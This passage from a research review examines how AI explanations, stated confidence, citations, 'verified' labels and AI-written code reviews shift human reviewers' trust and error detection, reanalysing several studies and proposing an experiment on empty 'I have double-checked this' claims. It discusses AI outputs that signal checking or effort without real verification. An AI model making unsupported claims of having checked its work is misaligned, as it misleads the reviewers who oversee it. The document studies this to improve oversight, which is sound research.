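Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers, right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations help them tell which are right. Their figures only partly support this. People who read the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Trace readers and readers of two-sided explanations were both correct in about 60% of their judgments. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call false trust, was highest in the group that saw no explanation.

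One-sided explanations come closer to supporting the conclusion, because acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0%. But acceptance of right answers rose much more, from 60.4% to 74.0%. Taken at face value, even one-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Most of these differences are uncertain because the study had so few participants. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong answers accepted runs from 44% to 64% without an explanation and from 37% to 57% with a two-sided one. A rough calculation suggests that one-sided explanations could lower the acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 10 points or raise it by as much as 18. Researchers would need more than 180 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference of 7 points, the gap observed between two-sided explanations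 and none.

Palod and colleagues compared every other group with the two-sided group, so they never tested one-sided explanations or traces against no explanation. The two-sided group did not differ significantly from the group without explanations in how often it accepted wrong answers (p = 0.156), but it made more correct judgments overall (p = 0.032). It also accepted fewer wrong answers than the one-sided group (p = 0.017). These last two differences were the only significant results among 12 tests of accuracy and acceptance, and the researchers report no correction for multiple tests. The paper also includes a simpler comparison of the one-sided and two-sided groups, in which the interval for the difference in accepting wrong answers includes zero.

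Si and colleagues had already found a difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations, which makes this result more believable. One of their groups read ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, without a verdict. When ChatGPT had judged a claim wrongly, this group was right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for the group that read the verdict and a one-sided explanation. But when ChatGPT had judged a claim correctly, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. ChatGPT could argue well for false statements. For example, it stated that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins when asked to support that claim, although he ranked fifth.

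A two-sided explanation can still give readers some reason to accept an answer if they notice that the case against it is weak. In one example from Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but identified none in the solution. Si and colleagues saw a more extreme form, in which ChatGPT sometimes argued for the same conclusion on both sides, and many participants adopted that conclusion.

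Full traces may have helped for a similar reason. Participants said a trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in only 56.5% of cases, compared with 83.0% for one-sided explanations. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, and most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. A raw trace can include hesitations and repeated attempts that a model leaves out when asked to explain why an answer is correct. These would make the trace less pleasant to read but more useful as evidence. Palod and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their study is too small to establish that traces help at all.

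### Null and contrary results

If explanations persuade people regardless of accuracy, more persuasive ones should do more harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course, with GPT-4o predictions to help them that were right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

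Marusich and colleagues expected accuracy to fall and reliance to rise as the language became more persuasive, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.44). People followed the AI most often when the explanation was neutral, and only this version produced significantly more reliance than the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly made people slower to decide. Their exaggerated wording may have put readers off.

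Reviewers may accept more of an AI's errors even when their overall accuracy is similar, as in the first section. If an AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong predictions by 5 points, reviewers' accuracy rises by only 2 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. An analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests a less favorable pattern, in which much of the extra reliance came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. They did not plan that analysis in advance, so the finding is tentative and needs testing in another experiment.

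Other research also finds little benefit on average. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis, led by Max Schemmer, in which explanations that list rules or important features often did not improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone did. They also cite Leichtmann and others (2024), who found that explanations did improve people's decisions in a mushroom-picking task.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, show that the correctness of an explanation matters, not only its presence. They asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings and gave some of them correct AI advice with incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanations made people perform worse, both with the AI's help and afterward when they worked alone. A false account can therefore do harm even when the work it describes is correct. For example, someone who learns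 from an agent's mistaken explanation of why its code works may repeat the mistake in their next project.

The results may also depend on how quickly people learn about their errors. Bansal, Marusich and their colleagues told participants after each decision whether it was correct, so participants could adjust their trust. A person reviewing an agent's code may discover an error weeks later or never, so explanations could mislead reviewers for longer outside the laboratory.

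### When explanations help people find errors

The measures from the first section make it easier to see what changed in the two other experiments with full acceptance-rate data. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means greater readiness to accept. The values come from group averages, so small differences mean little.

| Experiment | What people saw | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
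| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| | Verdict with one-sided explanation | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| | Arguments for and against | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| | Wikipedia passages | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| | Answer with explanation | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| | Answer with sources | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| | Answer with both | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Some groups in the experiment by Si and colleagues saw no verdict, so for them acceptance means agreeing with the verdict that ChatGPT gave elsewhere. The values for Kim and colleagues are negative because their misleading questions made people accept wrong answers more often than right ones.

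In both experiments, people were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had outside material to compare with the answer, such as Wikipedia passages or working links. An explanation can also help when it contains checkable facts, and ChatGPT's explanations for Si and colleagues drew on Wikipedia. But adding a one-sided explanation to an answer, as Kim and colleagues did, mostly made people more willing to accept the answer. A bare "I verified this" gives readers even less to check. If it has any effect, it probably makes people more willing to accept the work, although none of these experiments tested such a statement.

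Two-sided explanations look less impressive in this table than in the study by Palod and colleagues. In the study by Si and colleagues, people's ability to tell correct conclusions from incorrect ones (d′) was almost the same with one-sided and two-sided explanations, but their overall tendency to accept conclusions (c) changed a great deal. Two-sided explanations made people more cautious about all of ChatGPT's conclusions, including the correct ones.

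Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the acceptance rates Si and colleagues found imply that two-sided explanations lead to better decisions only when the AI is right less than 60% of the time. With the figures from Palod and colleagues, the limit is about 64%. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the rates from Si and colleagues imply that, in every 100 outputs, people given two-sided explanations would reject about 11 more correct ones and catch about 4 more wrong ones. Two-sided explanations would then be better only if accepting a wrong output did at least 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

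## Experiments on length, confident wording, citations and visible effort

Besides explaining its answers, an AI system can make its work look careful in ways that give readers little or nothing to inspect. It can write longer answers, use confident wording, attach links that few people open, or display the steps it is taking. These are very easy for a language model to produce, which makes them similar to an unsupported "I verified this".

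### Empty reasons and visible effort

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz tested whether people are more likely to grant a request when given an empty reason. Experimenters approached people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. When the experimenter had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

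The copying-machine study also tested large requests, though retellings often omit the result. When the experimenter had many pages to copy, 24% of people agreed whether they heard an empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when given a real reason. The famous rise from 60% to 93% for small requests is a difference of five people, because only about 15 heard each version. A partial replication by Folkes (1985) found that people did listen to the reason, and were less willing to do a small favor when the requester simply didn't want to wait. An empty "I checked this" might therefore sway a reviewer who is approving a small change without much scrutiny, but the copying-machine study is weak evidence about decisions where mistakes have serious consequences.

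Showing effort can make people value a result more, even when the result is the same. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a site that made them wait while it showed its work over one that returned identical results at once. The display backfired when a dating site then offered poor matches. A long list of steps may still impress reviewers when an AI's work is bad, because they often can't see its faults the way users of a dating site can see a poor match.

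*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Eiband and others (2019), in which "placebic" explanations of AI output, which carry no real information, could affect trust about as much as real explanations. It also cites a study by Lai and Tan in which stating the system's accuracy increased trust even when the stated accuracy was only 50%.

Spillner and colleagues found that bogus explanations had no significant effect on how often people switched to an AI's answer or on their opinions of the AI. They gave 80 people ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries each and asked whether each song had finished first or last. Participants then saw predictions from a pretend AI that was right half the time. One group also saw a justification for each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. When the AI disagreed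 with participants, they switched to its answer only about 8% of the time, with or without explanations. On a trust scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, but only 31 people filled in the questionnaire.

Participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they were right about two thirds of the time on their own, so they had little reason to switch. Still, most of those who commented on the explanations found them plausible. Participants knew that the AI had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, but none of them pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery.

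### Longer answers and "I am sure"

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, the model's confidence was the probability it internally assigned to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, answered by GPT-4o, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. Participants saw only the question and the model's text, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

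The researchers then sorted the answers into bins by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|.

Suppose a participant gives 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 50% confidence. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second are right, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. A second measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

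In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The participants' calibration error was much larger than the models', mostly because the participants were overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants. On the d′ scale from the first section, that is roughly 1.0 for the models and 0.3 for the participants.

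Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected an ordinary mix of questions would have overestimated the models' accuracy regardless of the explanations.

That objection doesn't apply to the second experiment, in which 179 people read answers that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People were most confident after a long explanation and least confident after none. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

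Stated certainty also strongly affected participants' confidence in all three groups. Because the researchers spread the three wordings evenly over the questions, "I am sure" was about as common on wrong answers as on right ones. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, but participants could not know that. They also saw all three wordings side by side and could compare them, so "I am sure" might have less effect when an assistant writes it every time.

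Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgments in which the two matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model gave a low probability. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because recognizing a doubtful answer did not tell them the correct one. A reviewer who can send work back would benefit more, since they can reject a doubtful answer without correcting it themselves. However, the estimate comes from filtering existing data, and nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

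Stating high confidence doesn't always raise trust. In a preregistered US experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), highlighting the AI's confidence in its conclusions lowered trust, whether that confidence was high or low. Highlighting may remind readers that the system can be wrong, while a phrase like "I am sure" reads as part of the answer.

### Hedged answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on 404 people. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI system that was right on half of the questions. One of these groups saw only answers without hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or from a general perspective ("It's not clear,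 but it seems...").

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than those who saw only plain answers (74.8% against 80.9%) and were right more often (72.8% against 63.9%). General hedges had weaker effects that were not significant. People without the AI were right 74.2% of the time, so first-person hedges only brought AI users back to about the accuracy of people working alone.

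An exploratory analysis in the paper separates the AI's right and wrong answers. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the analysis's estimates. For the group without the AI, agreement means matching the answer the AI gave elsewhere.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 | −0.20 |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
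| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| General group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| General group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Within each group, a hedge made people readier to reject the answer but no better at telling right from wrong, as expected given that the hedges appeared at random. Even on answers without a hedge, the first-person group accepted fewer of the AI's errors than people who never saw a hedge. Seeing hedges on some answers may have made this group more careful with all answers, but the estimates come from separate statistical models and the difference could be chance.

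Hedges also changed where people looked for information. In the first-person group, 34.1% reported using their own internet search when the answer had a hedge, compared with 23.0% when it did not. A hedge can therefore be useful even if it carries no information about the answer, because it prompts people to look elsewhere. A claim of having checked might have the opposite effect and persuade people that they don't need to look. Kim, Liao and colleagues didn't test confident wording, but they warn that first-person expressions of confidence may worsen overreliance. Their warning applies to claims such as "I have double-checked this".

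### Citations that few people open

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had about 300 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant web pages, and others got random pages from other participants' questions. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed the web address when the mouse was held over it.

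Ding and colleagues found that people gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations, and that five citations did no better than one. Random citations earned significantly less trust than relevant ones. The abstract says that even random citations raised trust, but the main text compares them directly with no citations only for answers whose citations people had checked. In that comparison, answers with random citations averaged 7.55 and answers without citations averaged 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance. The test of the number of citations also treats some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so it overstates the certainty of its result.

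*Human Trust in AI Search* reports an experiment in which links and citations raised trust even when they were incorrect or invented.

Participants in the study by Ding and colleagues checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and trusted those answers less. Participants chose what to check, and people who already doubt an answer have more reason to look at its source, so this result doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Ding and colleagues expected checking to go with lower trust because they treat monitoring someone as a sign of distrust. Their analysis accounts for whether citations were random, but it can't remove the effect of doubts that participants had before checking.

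Other evidence suggests that prior doubt explains at least some of the difference. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found that people were more likely to choose to verify an answer they already doubted. Checking may also lower trust directly. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar randomly assigned 477 people to an assistant with no verification feature, a verification cue, a required check or an optional check. The assistant gave false information, and acting on the feature made it less credible to participants. Because some people had to check regardless of their doubts, a design like this can separate the effect of checking from that of prior doubt. But all of the information was false, so the result doesn't show whether checking would have increased trust in true answers.

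*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) also reports low rates of checking. In its user study, people hovered over references at most about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, while satisfaction stayed high. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that sources can help people reject wrong answers. For readers who never open the sources, however, a citation works mainly as a sign of diligence.

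In everyday use, AI systems often invoke sources without giving any. Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable answer in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. Their word-matching method detected appeals to research, reports, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers and written-out links in 1.33%. An audit suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were false matches, which would reduce the first figure to about 21%. Some links may have been lost when people exported their conversations.

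When an answer contained these appeals to authority, users were more likely to ask for evidence, and also more likely to dispute the answer, relative to moving on. Biswas and Lin did not control what the assistants wrote, so this could be because answers on contested questions both cite authorities more often and provoke more objections. The finding still counts against assuming that an appeal to authority simply makes people stop asking questions.

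### Disclaimers, labels and second opinions

Many AI products display a disclaimer advising users to verify the answers. Knor and colleagues tested such disclaimers in a preregistered conjoint experiment, a design that randomly combines features to estimate the effect of each. They showed 1,417 people in Germany answers to questions about the 2024 European elections and varied the disclaimer, the cited source, the topic and whether the content was true. Neither disclaimers nor sources significantly increased the chance that people chose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources reduced it.

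Knor and colleagues suggest that verification cues may make people less inclined to scrutinize answers. Their result for credible sources fits this suggestion. Disclaimers did not significantly increase verification, which is weaker evidence than a decrease would be. The experiment also measured what people said they would verify, and people may verify less in practice.

Labels marking material as already checked are closer to an AI's claim of having checked. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studied a university economics course that gave students AI-generated podcasts and study guides labeled "AI-generated and academically verified". A named tutor had checked and corrected them. Students' marks rose by 2.34 points out of 50 relative to the comparison. In interviews, students described the label as a reason to use the material, though they still examined it critically. No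 group received the same material without the label, so the study can't isolate the label's effect. Such a label could also stay on the material after the tutor had stopped checking it.

Participants in *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) reported trusting an AI tool more because it offered sources, a "double check" function and a way to compare results. One participant felt that the tool made an effort to support its answers, whereas other AI tools seemed indifferent to accuracy. These comments were about the design as a whole, but they suggest that people trust a tool more when it offers to check.

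*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of verification language. Participants judged whether AI answers were correct using the source document alone, the document with extracted passages, or the document with a language model's explanation and recommended verdict. The explanation led people to accept more answers and miss errors, while the passages led them to accept fewer answers. Participants did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the other aids, but it increased their trust in the AI that had written the answers. A favorable second opinion therefore seems to increase trust in the system being judged. However, the explanation gave reasons and could vary with the answer, unlike a fixed sentence saying that an AI had checked its work.

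### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an AI saying it has checked its work. Searches have found no experiment that keeps the output the same and varies only a sentence such as "I have double-checked this" or a "verified" badge. One may exist, but for now the effect of such claims on reviewers' trust has to be inferred from experiments on related cues.

These experiments suggest that an AI's account of its own checking would raise reviewers' trust somewhat. "I am sure" raised confidence when it carried no information, and the explanation given with a verdict made people miss errors. However, the bogus Eurovision explanations changed little, and highlighting high confidence reduced trust. A claim of having checked could have a stronger effect than "I am sure", because a real check would be a good reason for confidence. The size of the effect is unknown.

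A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Participants could review 20 short outputs, such as summaries of expense reports, after learning that half contain an error. They would earn money for each output they correctly accept or reject. Each person would see one of five versions.

| Version | What accompanies every output |
|---|---|
| Bare | Nothing |
| Filler | "I have finished the task." |
| General claim | "I have double-checked this." |
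| Specific claim | "I recalculated every total, and they all match." |
| Badge | A "verified" mark from the interface |

The filler sentence would control for length and politeness. The claims would accompany right and wrong outputs equally often, so they would carry no information about which outputs were right. The researchers could then compare both acceptance rates, d′ and c across the versions. If the claims affect reviewers the way one-sided explanations mostly seem to, c would fall and d′ would stay about the same.

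Participants could reasonably assume that an assistant reserves such claims for good work, so a further group should learn in advance that this assistant adds the sentence to everything. If the effect disappears in that group, the excess trust comes from a wrong guess about when the assistant adds the sentence, as in the second section's worked example. If it persists, the wording itself is persuasive, much like the empty reason at the copying machine. Another group should see the claim on only half of the outputs, as with the hedges, because it may have more effect when some outputs lack it.

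The experiment should also let people check the original receipts, perhaps by pressing a button and waiting 30 seconds. This would show whether the claim discourages checking. The researchers could avoid the selection problem in the citation study by opening the receipts automatically for some randomly chosen outputs and withholding them for others.

Such a study would need to be larger than most of those above. Suppose reviewers accept 50% of wrong outputs without the claim and 55% with it. Researchers would need about 1,560 independent judgments of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need about 300 people, each judging ten wrong outputs. The five main versions would need about 1,500 people in total, roughly as many as Knor and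 colleagues recruited.

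## Experiments with people reviewing code

Code reviewers have to do more than accept or reject an answer. They read the lines a change adds and removes, look for faults nobody has pointed out, and decide whether to merge the change into the main code. They can also run the code. Researchers have tested how AI recommendations, authorship labels and AI-written review comments affect this work. An earlier experiment involved people writing code with AI help.

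Rahman and colleagues summarize an experiment in which Perry and others (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. People with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. That result is consistent with an AI's account of its own checking causing excess trust. But the participants were judging code they had helped to write, and the comparison doesn't show whether anything the assistant told them about the code made them more confident.

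### Recommendations with and without reasons

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested how explanations affect reviewers' trust in an AI's advice about pull requests. They recruited 34 people online who knew Python, about half of them working developers. Each person reviewed nine real pull requests to a public collection of Python algorithms, each with at most 54 changed lines. The project had accepted four and rejected five.

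GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each of nine pull requests. For three of them, participants saw only this recommendation. For another three, they also saw a list of reasons averaging 320 words. For the last three, they saw the reasons and could hover over highlighted lines of code to read further explanations, which averaged another 473 words. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each set of three.

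| What accompanied the code | Stated trust (1 to 5) | Agreement with the AI | Average time per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.67% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89.22% | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, reasons and line-by-line explanations | 3.99 | 77.45% | 166 seconds |

Stated trust rose with the amount of detail, but agreement was highest at the middle level. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two differences in trust and agreement were significant: people trusted the AI more with the fullest explanations than with none, and they agreed with it more when they saw reasons than when they saw only a recommendation. The drop in agreement from 89% to 77% could be due to chance (corrected p = 0.063). The differences in time were not significant.

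Agreement with the AI was identical to accuracy in this experiment, because Gao and colleagues used the project's own decisions as the right answers and the AI's recommendation matched them on all nine pull requests. Participants never saw a wrong recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether reasons make people more willing to accept any advice, including bad advice, or help them reject bad advice.

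The experiment can't reveal excess trust either, because the AI was correct on all nine pull requests. The questionnaire statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time" was therefore true here, although participants could not have known this and a typical AI reviewer would not justify such trust. The project's decisions are also an imperfect standard of correctness, since a maintainer may reject working code for other reasons, such as duplication.

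Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give reviewers more to question. All the written comments they classified as disagreeing with or unsure about the AI's reasoning came from people reading the fullest explanations. One participant accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting, because the AI's argument seemed to contradict its conclusion. Gao and colleagues say that such disagreement may reflect better-calibrated trust. But by the standard they used, each disagreement was a mistake, so showing this benefit would require an experiment that includes wrong advice.

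At a typical speed of 240 words a minute, reading the reasons and all the line-by-line explanations would take about 200 seconds, but participants spent an average of 166 seconds on the whole task, including looking at the code. Many of them must have given their highest trust ratings to explanations they had not read in full. The explanations may have raised trust partly because they looked thorough.

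A programming error also weakens the comparison. The software was meant to assign the sets of pull requests to the three levels of explanation at random, but its shuffling method made some pairings more common than others. Some of the difference in agreement may therefore come from the pull requests rather than the explanations. Suppose people agreed with the AI 95% of the time on one set, 78% on another and 60% on the third, whatever explanation they saw. Suppose also that half the participants saw reasons with the first set and a fifth saw them with the third, and that these shares were reversed for bare recommendations. The error alone would then create a gap in agreement of about 10 points between reasons and bare recommendations.

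That would be less than half of the 22.5-point gap between giving reasons and giving none, so reasons probably did increase agreement. But it would be almost as large as the 12-point gap between the middle level and the fullest explanations, so the claim that agreement peaks at moderate detail needs another test.

### Labels that name an AI as the author

If reviewers are more suspicious of code they know an AI wrote, that might offset some of the effect of the AI's reassuring language. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues mostly reported such suspicion, but there is little sign of it in the largest experiments.

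Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 people to review a code change and accept or reject a suggested revision included in it. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. They counted how often people accepted incorrect revisions and rejected correct ones.

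The label had no statistically significant effect on these decisions. People accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex (p < 0.05), and the label didn't measurably change that effect.

The result for labels does not rule out a moderate effect. If half the participants judged an incorrect revision, there would have been only about 96 such people under each label. An experiment of that size can reliably detect a difference in acceptance of about 20 percentage points, but would often miss a 10-point difference.

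Singh and colleagues had expected complexity to matter because it makes reviewers less certain and more likely to rely on a suggestion they have already seen. By the same reasoning, an AI's claim that "all tests pass" might influence reviewers most on complex changes, where they most need their own judgment. This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment read such a claim.

Labels disclosing AI use also had little effect in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained errors that the researchers had planted. The engineers saw randomly assigned labels for whether the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

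Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. The estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.03 on a standardized scale (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). Butler and colleagues did not check whether every participant noticed the disclosure. Some did notice it. Engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code labeled as AI-assisted, compared with 7 of 236 on other code.

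The same engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when the label named a senior author. The effects were small (0.15 for the code and 0.18 for the author's competence), and the label did not change the number of comments reviewers wrote. Seniority may be some evidence of quality in everyday work, but in this experiment the label accompanied good and bad code equally often, so it gave no information about quality. It still influenced experienced reviewers who could inspect the code themselves. A claim of having checked could affect them similarly, although seniority is a more familiar cue.

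Reviewers may not notice what influences them. Butler and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which every participant looked at the author's profile picture but only 2% reported doing so. Asking reviewers whether the statement "tests pass" affected their decision would therefore be a poor substitute for varying the statement and observing what they accept.

Earlier studies did find a penalty for AI. Huang and others (2020) showed 37 students code changes labeled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted fewer of the changes labeled as a machine's, although the association was small and the supposed author was an automated repair tool rather than a language model. Gai and others found that engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated colleagues who used AI as 9% less competent. Almost all of that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.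 Butler and colleagues found no penalty at Microsoft, possibly because 97.8% of their participants used AI to write code.

In a laboratory experiment described in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants faulty code from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and told half of them that a language model had written it. According to a preprint on the same experiment, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), the informed participants were better at finding and repairing the faults. They also used tools for tracing code, such as text search, about 65% more often, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

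This result is compatible with the null results for labels. Participants in Tang's experiment had to repair the code, so being more suspicious could lead them to search more, whereas participants in Singh's had to make a single decision. The benefit may also be overstated, since each group had only 14 people. A warning that prompted students to search harder in 2024 may have less effect on engineers who now review AI-assisted code every day.

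### Comments that direct a reviewer's attention

An AI can also write the review itself. Its list of problems is useful, but it can lead the reader to assume that the AI has checked the rest of the code and found it sound. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who reviewed small programs containing seeded errors. They did 24 reviews from scratch, 24 starting from a ChatGPT review that listed 42% of the seeded errors on average, and 24 starting from a list of every seeded error, which the researchers had prepared but presented as automatically generated.

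| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | List of all seeded errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average issues supplied | 0 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Average supplied issues kept | 0 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (by subtraction) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Seeded errors in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

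Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found no more seeded errors than developers who worked alone. They kept most of ChatGPT's comments and mostly looked at the lines it had discussed. Their final reviews were longer, but the additional issues were mainly minor. ChatGPT missed some serious errors, such as a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal, which is base 16.

If developers alone find 50% of the errors and ChatGPT independently finds 42%, the two together should find roughly 71%. They probably tend to find the same easy errors, so the true figure would be lower. But it would be as low as the observed 50% only if ChatGPT found nothing that the developers would have missed. Otherwise, ChatGPT's review must have kept the developers from finding some errors they would have found alone.

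Many of ChatGPT's comments were valid, so developers who kept most of them were not necessarily relying on it too much. The AI reviews did not make developers more confident in their final reviews. They also didn't save time, even when the supplied list was complete, because developers still had to understand each comment and compare it with the code. The problem was that developers could weigh each comment carefully and still search too little of the code that ChatGPT had not commented on.

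Comments from human reviewers seem less harmful. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers reviewed a code change, and about half of them could see one comment from an earlier reviewer. When the comment pointed out a missing check for an empty value, which reviewers often overlook, 13 of 21 developers found another error of the same kind, compared with 2 of 17 without the comment. A comment about a more familiar kind of error had no significant effect.

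Spadini and colleagues also found no significant evidence that a comment distracted developers from other kinds of errors. Across the two versions of the experiment, 27 of the 43 developers who saw a comment found the unrelated error (63%), compared with 30 of the 42 who saw none (71%). A simple confidence interval for the difference runs from 28 percentage points lower with a comment to 11 points higher, so comments could still be a substantial distraction. A single comment may also steer attention less than a full AI review, because nobody would mistake one remark for a review of the whole program.

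Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the human has finished, but developers may not like that order. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, reported in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred a tool that presented an AI review at the start over one they could consult on request. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment measured what developers liked, and they may find more errors with a different order.

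### Reading code and running it

Like the more general experiments, the code experiments found that added detail raises stated trust, even when people are unlikely to have read it all. They also found that stated trust and behavior can change in different ways, as they did for Gao and colleagues. But none of the code experiments varied an AI's explanation while recording how often reviewers followed both right and wrong advice. This section therefore has no d′ table like those in the earlier sections, and it is still unknown whether explanations help code reviewers tell good advice from bad.

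Participants in the experiments on drug choices or factual questions knew which answer they had to judge, but code reviewers also have to find the faults. A reviewer may examine ten lines carefully and miss an error in the eleventh, so an AI's account of its checking can mislead by drawing attention away from an error as well as by persuading the reviewer that the code is correct.

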